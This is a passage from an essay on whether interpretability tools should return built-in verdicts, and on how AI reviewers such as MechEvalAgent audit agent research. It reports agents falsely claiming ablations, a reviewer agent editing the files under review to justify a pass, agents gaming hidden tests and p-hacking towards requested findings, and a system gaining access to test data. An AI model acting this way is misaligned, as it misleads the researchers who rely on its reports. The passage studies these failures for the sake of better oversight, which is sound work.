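|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Which result does the sentence rest on? | report.md, then the tool-call trace | One of 40 calls to the steering tool |
| Label | Who chose the word "causal"? | The tool-call trace | The tool returned it and the agent copied it |
| Cutoff | How large must an effect be to count as causal, and who decided? | The source code of the tool, in the version the agent used | 10 points, set by the toolmaker |
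| Raw value | How large was the effect, and compared with what? | results/steering.json | 29 refusals out of 50 with direction 12, and 23 out of 50 with one random direction |
| Prompt set | Which cases does the number cover? | prompts.json | 50 requests that all begin with the same sentence about an exam |

The 12-point gap comes from just six more refusals. If the model had answered two of those requests, the gap would be 8 points and the label would be "not supported". The number of calls matters even more, because about seven of the 40 directions would pass the cutoff by chance if none had any effect and the answers with and without each direction were independent. Every request also begins with the same sentence, so the effect may depend on it.

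The reviewer could replace the claim with "With direction 12, the model refused 29 of 50 exam-style requests, compared with 23 for one random direction. This was one of 40 directions tested." Readers could then see how weak the evidence is.

The cutoff is the easiest step to miss because it is in a package the agent installed or on someone else's server, while the other answers are all in the run's own folder. A reviewer could read every line the agent wrote and never see it. If the rule came from a skill file or server instructions instead, a complete trace would contain it, but a log that omits the system prompt might not.

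A reviewer of work done with openinterp-mcp would depend heavily on what the researcher had saved. The part of the software on the researcher's laptop keeps only a list of session addresses, while the activations and probes stay in the session that runs the model. To protect privacy, OpenInterp keeps no logs or database of queries. The raw values may therefore disappear with the session unless someone saves them. In the project's example, the command for the causality check specifies a position in the model but no prompts, so the reviewer would also have to find out which prompts the tool used.

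Missing files are a common problem. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Text*, looked at 188 repositories from an automated research system and judged that only 96 had enough material to audit. Of the other 92, 79 lacked a dataset or a trained model. Shen and colleagues sensibly class these as unverifiable, since a missing file doesn't show that a claim is wrong.

### AI reviewers that run the code

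An AI reviewer can do much of this tracing, and it has time to run the code. In a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, University of Chicago computer scientist Tan argued that the bottleneck in automated interpretability had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting them. Tan described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when their code contained none. Others claimed a "causal validation" but had used checks that weren't causal. One agent's validation step only checked whether a component was on the agent's starting list.

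A missing ablation doesn't show in the report but is fairly easy to find in the code. Other mismatches are harder to find. Shen and colleagues list results typed directly into a script, and methods that exist in the code but never run. They argue that a reviewer must both read the code and run it. Reading can reveal that a method is missing but can't confirm that the code produced the reported numbers. Running the code can reproduce the numbers even if the method differs from the one in the paper.

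Tan's group built a reviewer called MechEvalAgent, which Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tested on interpretability research. It runs on Claude Code with Goodfire's Scribe and fills in a checklist of yes-or-no items about three qualities:

- **Coherence:** The plan, code, results and conclusions match, and the agent did what the researcher asked.
- **Reproducibility:** The code runs, and a fresh agent that can't see the report gets the same findings, with numbers within 5% of the originals.
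- **Generalisability:** The finding also holds for at least one example from a new model or new data, and any new method works on a similar task. The reviewer has up to three attempts to find a suitable model or dataset.

The test covered 30 projects, of which ten were agents' attempts to replicate published research, ten were agents' studies of open questions, and ten were published projects by people. Three of the researchers behind MechEvalAgent reviewed the same projects with the same checklist, one person per project. They took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while MechEvalAgent usually needed under 30 minutes for an agent's project and about an hour for a human one.

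MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 failures that people found, plus 51 that they didn't. The 67 out of 87 is better evidence that it can find real problems than its overall agreement with people, which was more than 80% of items. MechEvalAgent passed about three-quarters of the items, and people recorded fewer failures than it did, so a reviewer that passed everything would also have agreed with people roughly 80% of the time.

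Some of the 51 extra failures are probably minor or mistaken. MechEvalAgent ran three times, and an item failed if any run failed it. It also flagged repeated blocks of code that people considered acceptable. Still, the human reviewers rated its assessments above 4.7 out of 5 on average, and several of the problems it found were clearly important. In one project, the research agent had calculated a score from only the first 20 examples without disclosing this, and the human reviewer hadn't noticed. In another, removing the circuit that the research agent had identified did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random components.

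The most relevant case for verdict rules was a replication of the indirect object identification circuit. The research agent concluded that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, although its circuit scored −4.2% on a measure of how much of the model's performance the circuit preserved. MechEvalAgent flagged the contradiction. It also reasonably objected that the agent's attention thresholds were arbitrary.

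People caught things that MechEvalAgent missed. In a study of multilingual instructions, a human reviewer noticed that an agent had presented a neuron's score of +0.13 as an average over the whole task, when it came from translation alone. In early runs, MechEvalAgent also sometimes edited the files under review to justify a pass. Stricter prompts and file restrictions mostly prevented this. It also tended to use ambiguities in the checklist as a reason to pass an item.

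The AI reviewer agreed with people much less often when it could not run the code. A version that saw only the report and another that could read the code but not run it each agreed with people on only about 45% of items, partly because they marked too many items as failed. The report alone is a poor basis for judging the work, whether the reviewer is an AI or a person.

### When the reviewer trusts the same tool

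MechEvalAgent could object to the attention thresholds because they were visible in the agent's work. If a tool had applied them internally and returned only "causal", the project would have contained no threshold to question. The fresh agent that repeats the experiment would probably call the same tool, get the same label and confirm the finding.

Giving the reviewer the tool's documentation could make this worse. For example, a reviewer that reads the TransformerLens skill file to learn the method may accept the file's flawed test for induction heads as the standard and repeat the research agent's mistake.

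Tests with planted errors may not reveal problems with built-in verdict rules. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every step, along with audit agents that can search the record, trace claims and rerun analyses. When the researchers inserted errors into the record, an audit agent identified them with an F1 score of 96.5%. People who worked with an audit agent reported findings that matched the inserted errors at nine times the rate of people who had only the paper and code. Audit agents also found a real fault, which was that the system had gained access to test data while developing a model. The team went back to an earlier checkpoint, blocked that access and repeated the affected work.

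These results are a good reason to keep detailed records and let an AI search them. An audit agent can find a corrupted claim by comparing it with the rest of the record. This doesn't work for a verdict based on a bad cutoff, because the tool's output, the trace and the agent's report all contain the same verdict, such as "causal".

A reviewer might judge a run better without seeing the tool's verdict. Bai and colleagues hide the original report from the agent that repeats an experiment, so that it can't copy the conclusions. Researchers could likewise hide the tool's verdict and documentation, give the reviewer the raw numbers and prompts, and ask for a conclusion. If that conclusion differed from the tool's verdict, a person would know to check the cutoff.

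This is only a proposal, and Tan said in the talk that the group did not yet know how to evaluate MechEvalAgent itself. One way to start would be to plant a wrong cutoff in a tool, show some reviewers the tool's label and others only the numbers, and count how many in each group object.

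## Whether research tools should return verdicts

If a tool's label can mislead both the agent that ran an experiment and the agent that reviews it, toolmakers might do better to leave labels out. But then someone else has to decide what the measurements mean. The rule for interpreting them could come from the toolmaker, from whoever reads them, or from a researcher who writes it for the study in advance. Working tools use each of these approaches, but no published interpretability experiment seems to have compared them.

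### A rule fixed in the tool

The best argument for built-in verdicts is that, without them, agents can skew their conclusions towards the results they are asked for. In the immigration study by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude Code left out its decision rule more often, and usually reversed its verdict, when told to select favourable results. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a statistically significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, whereas a single test chosen in advance would produce one 5% of the time. The prompt encouraged significant results, so a neutral prompt would probably give lower rates. Some agents corrected their *p*-values for multiple tests, but this didn't solve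 the problem because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

AutoMechInterp, an open-source toolkit hosted under the GitHub name FCIStud, evaluates claims about mechanisms so that the agent doesn't decide whether they hold. It doesn't search for mechanisms itself. An agent or researcher submits a claim with four files: a protocol with the cutoffs and controls, a list of hypotheses, the raw result of every intervention, and hashes (digital fingerprints) of the other three. The toolkit then runs checks, such as those on controls, robustness and statistics. The same files in the same software environment should always give the same outcome.

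Each check in AutoMechInterp returns "pass", "fail" or "not_evaluated". The toolkit's *Concepts* page explains that the third value separates missing evidence from contradictory evidence. If an agent steers along a candidate direction but never tries a random one, a toolkit with only two values would have to pass a control that nobody ran, or fail it. Failing it would cast doubt on the claim by suggesting that random directions had worked just as well. A result of "not_evaluated" shows that the agent still needs to run the control.

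The third value can also hide missing evidence. ZenML's *Deterministic evaluations* describes checks on recorded agent runs that mark a result "HOLD" when there is insufficient evidence and leave it out of pass rates. With 6 passes, 2 failures and 12 holds, the pass rate would be 75%, although only 30% of the checks had passed. Reports should therefore give all three counts.

A more serious objection is that a fixed rule gives an agent a target. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents to rebuild a data table as a reusable software library. In 12 runs, the agents could call a set of 222 hidden tests that returned only the tests' names and whether they passed. Eleven of these runs scored 221 or 222. But in seven of the 12, at least one of four core functions was missing from the library or unused there, because the agent had written it directly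 into the demo that the tests examined. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents scored only 148 to 189, but this problem never occurred.

AutoMechInterp allows something similar. If controls show strong effects, AutoMechInterp's *Submitting A Claim Bundle* advises authors to "redesign controls and baseline comparisons" and resubmit. Sometimes the control is faulty, but a strong effect from a random direction may also mean that the claim is wrong. An agent could keep redesigning the control until the claim passed. To address this, AutoMechInterp's *Standards and Governance* sets out a plan for hidden stress tests written by different people from those who wrote the rest. Hidden tests worked well when Anthropic's fellows used them on agents' training methods, but AutoMechInterp has not yet introduced them.

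### Measurements and a statement of method

Toolmakers can't know whether a user wants rough leads or a result to publish, or which model and prompts the study will use. On this view, a tool should report what it measured and how it did so, and leave the conclusion to someone who knows the study.

NeuronScope mostly works this way. Its circuit tool takes one prompt and ranks a model's attention heads and neurons by how much they directly add to the predicted word's score. It then sets the output of each top candidate to zero, one at a time, and returns how much the score falls. It also reports, in a "method" field, that it used single-component ablation and not full path patching, which would swap signals between two contrasting prompts to trace the routes they take.

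The difference matters when components can substitute for each other. If two heads both supply "Tokyo" and either one is enough, the tool would return only a small drop in score for removing each head alone, and an agent could wrongly conclude that neither matters. With the method field, the agent at least has a reason to try removing both.

Even NeuronScope involves some interpretation, since its description refers to finding components that "actually move the prediction". But it has no cutoff for how large a drop has to be to count.

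Agents may ignore caveats. In half of the 12 runs with tests, Ma and colleagues told the agents to use the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". GPT-5.5 still bypassed the library in both of the runs where it used the tests. Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed it in none of its three runs with this advice and in two of three without it, so the caveat may have helped with Claude. It's hard to be sure, because there were so few runs and the instructions also differed in other ways.

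Someone who favors returning measurements can reply that a bare verdict comes with no caveat at all. A caveat in a structured field also depends less on the agent than one in a manual, because the software that assembles the report can copy "single-component ablation" next to every result, whatever the agent writes.

### A rule chosen for each study

The third approach has the person who knows the study make the decision before anyone knows the result. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the benefit in randomised experiments with no true effect. Eleven language models each had ten rounds to refine their analysis. When the models could see the estimated effect after each round and choose which analysis to report, 11.1% of the reported results were false positives.

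He and his colleagues then split the data into batches. The agent had to settle on its analysis of each batch before seeing the outcomes, and could use them only to improve its analysis of later batches. The false-positive rate fell to 6.8%, about the same as the 7.5% for the models' first analyses, which they had chosen before seeing any results. Both rates are above the intended 5%, so the rule removed the extra false positives caused by searching but did not correct every fault in the analysis.

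Two software tools enforce parts of this approach. agent-xray grades recorded agent runs on features such as loops and error rates, using rules in a file that anyone can read and edit. Its developers call the default rules generic starting points and advise users to write their own before trying to improve an agent. They also describe grades as "triage signals, not verdicts". If the rules change partway through a run, agent-xray raises an EVALUATION_DRIFT alert instead of mixing grades from the old and new rules. Without such an alert, an agent could raise its cutoff from 10 to 15 points halfway through a study, and the later directions would look worse only because the cutoff had changed.

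DCP Harness, an early-stage wrapper for Claude Code, is stricter. The person who sets up the task registers every threshold and sample size before the main run, and the software reveals private scores only after the agent has committed to all its candidates in that phase.

Fixing only part of the analysis may not be enough. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave agents opposing beliefs about questions such as whether coffee is healthy. Each agent fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. The two sides reached different conclusions from the same data, even when the researchers had specified which quantity to estimate. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reports. Alizadeh and colleagues had found no detectable effect of a stated belief, perhaps because their agents didn't have to pick a single estimate. A plan should therefore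 also specify which estimate will count.

A researcher can also bias the test, deliberately or not, before registering anything. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that anyone can run a released model as often as they like, so a researcher could find a result first and then register a rule that it passes. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that doesn't exist yet. Interpretability researchers who can't wait for a new model could ask a colleague to hold back the prompts for the final test.

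Gunsilius and colleagues object that specifying everything in advance would also remove the flexibility that makes agents useful. The batch method answers this objection well when data can arrive in stages, because the agent can still learn from each stage.

### A model that nobody calibrated the rule on

Suppose a toolmaker chose a 10-point cutoff using a model in which random directions change refusals by 0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 4. If the changes follow a bell curve, the tool would wrongly call about 0.6% of random directions "causal". On a new model with a standard deviation of 9, it would wrongly call about 13% of them "causal".

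Some evidence suggests that a well-tested rule can transfer to new networks. *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* fixed its thresholds in advance, then predicted which parts of 300 new networks used a particular mechanism. Its predictions were right 97.8% of the time and covered 92% of the real cases. But these were Elman networks, a simple type of recurrent network, so the result is weak evidence about a new large language model.

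A tool could instead recalibrate by steering the new model along several hundred random directions and setting the cutoff so that only 1% of them reach it. This would control false positives, but it wouldn't show how many causal directions the rule missed. If the tool can't recalibrate, it should return "not evaluated".

Tools that return only measurements avoid giving invalid labels. NeuronScope's developer could hardly calibrate a cutoff for each of the 249 model checkpoints and aliases the tool supports. However, without a verdict, the agent has to judge whether a drop of 2 is large, and it knows no more about a new model than the toolmaker does. The tool could help by also returning the drops for 20 randomly chosen components for comparison.

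Researchers who set their own rule have the same problem, and a rule locked in advance can be badly wrong. In *What survives control calibration*, one such rule rejected every explanation in three test settings, including a correct one that had been planted on purpose. Testing the rule on a case with a known answer before locking it could have revealed this. For a new model, researchers would do better to fix a procedure, such as "the cutoff is the 99th percentile of random directions on a separate set of pilot prompts", than a number. This seems the best option because it doesn't depend on experience with other models.

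### A result just below the cutoff

Suppose steering raises refusals by 9 points more than random directions do, with a 95% interval of 3 to 15 points, and the cutoff is 10. The data can't distinguish 9 from 10, but a built-in rule returns "not supported". Defenders of the rule can fairly reply that every cutoff has cases just below it, and that an agent allowed to change the cutoff would probably change it in the direction it preferred.

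If a tool passes any direction with a measured effect of at least 10 points, an agent can get a pass by trying repeatedly. Suppose a direction's true effect is only 5 points and each measurement has a standard error of 3. One attempt passes about 5% of the time, but an agent that makes 20 attempts with fresh prompts has a 63% chance of at least one pass. The tool could number its calls and require stronger evidence after each one.

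AutoMechInterp's hashes don't prevent this. In its *Tutorial*, the author computes them last, from the finished files. They can show that nobody changed the files later, but not that the cutoffs came before the results or that there were no earlier attempts. Publishing a hash of the protocol before the run would show that the cutoffs came first. Ruling out earlier attempts would require a log of every attempt.

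If a tool returns only measurements, no label changes abruptly between 9 and 10 points, but one agent could call 9 points "a clear causal effect" and another could call it noise. Reporting a confidence interval makes such disagreement less likely. Ordinary intervals become unreliable if an agent checks them repeatedly and stops when it likes the answer. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this kind of problem for interventions such as patching and ablation. Anytime-valid intervals remain reliable however often the agent checks them, so it could keep adding prompts until the whole interval was above or below 10 points.

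A researcher's own rule can include a plan for close results. For example, if the interval contains the cutoff, the agent collects 200 more prompts once and then reports whatever it finds. A good result could still miss an arbitrary cutoff, but if the agent reports that "the gap was 9 points and our criterion was 10", readers can disagree with the cutoff without wondering when the researcher set it.

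If nobody fixed a rule in advance, Gunsilius and colleagues offer a partial repair. They rerun the agent on many subsamples of the data, and compare how often it picks the same analysis when the result looks favourable with how often it picks it overall. The ratio, *λ*, corrects the reported *p*-value:

corrected *p* = *λ* × reported *p*

If the agent picks the analysis twice as often when it looks favourable, the correction raises a *p*-value of 0.03 to 0.06, above the 0.05 cutoff. In simulations, the method brought false positives close to 5%. However, it requires many extra runs and corrects only for the agent's choices. It can't measure the bias a researcher adds by repeatedly changing the prompt after seeing results.

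### What a verdict should carry

These cases favour tools that always return their measurements and also apply the researcher's rule if there is one. ZenML's checks come close to this. Five describe a run without passing or failing it, and another five return verdicts only on rules the user supplies. A built-in verdict is still useful when the researcher has no rule, as long as readers get enough information to overrule it.

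The record below is a proposal based on this reasoning, not an established standard. It uses a made-up result for a steering experiment.

| Field | Example | Why it is there |
|---|---|---|
| Raw value | The model refused 112 of 200 prompts with direction 7 (56%), and 47% on average with 20 random directions. The gap is 9 points (95% interval: 3 to 15). | Readers can apply their own standard. |
| Cutoff | 10 points; toolmaker's default | Readers can see how close the result was and who drew the line. |
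| Rule version | refusal-gap 2.1 | If the rule proves wrong, people can find the results that used it. |
| Calibration cases | Two chat models. The rule labelled 34 of 40 directions with known effects "causal", and 6 of 200 directions known to do nothing. | Readers can estimate how often the label is right. |
| Void if | The model is not one of those two; there are fewer than 100 prompts; random directions move refusals by more than 5 points; or the agent has tested other directions. None applies here. | The rule doesn't return a label where nobody has tested it. |
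| Label | Not supported | This is the verdict itself. |
| Label under nearby cutoffs | "Causal" at 5, 8 and 9 points; "not supported" at 10 and 12 | Readers can see that the label depends on the cutoff. |

On a new model, the first void condition would apply and the label would change to "not evaluated", but the raw value would stay. But when openinterp-mcp returns only "causal", a reader can't tell whether the rule was made for that case.

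The void conditions should also cover the tool's own parts. For example, if another model counts the refusals, the rule should be void when that model disagrees too often with human graders. In *Probing is not enough*, SIEVE's developer worried that a system that examines a probe but trusts its own judges and controls still rests on an unexamined assumption, only a less visible one. SIEVE therefore checks its judges and controls first, and withholds the strong claim if one is broken.

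The rule version matters most after a mistake, when people need to find every copy of the rule and every later conclusion that relied on it.

The last row might lead an agent to choose the 8-point cutoff so it can report "causal", so the record should ideally include error rates for nearby cutoffs. Suppose that at 8 points the rule would correctly label 36 of the 40 real effects but also label 14 of the 200 useless directions "causal". If 5% of the directions an agent tests are causal, about 60% of "causal" labels would be right at the 10-point cutoff, but only about 40% at 8 points.

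An agent might still copy the label and drop everything else. To make this harder, the tool could return the label only within a longer phrase, such as "not supported at 10 points; gap 9, interval 3 to 15", and the software that assembles the report could reject any version that shortens the phrase. It is not known whether this would make agents' conclusions more accurate, but researchers could test this by adding a group of runs with the full record to the proposed experiment on three versions of a rule.
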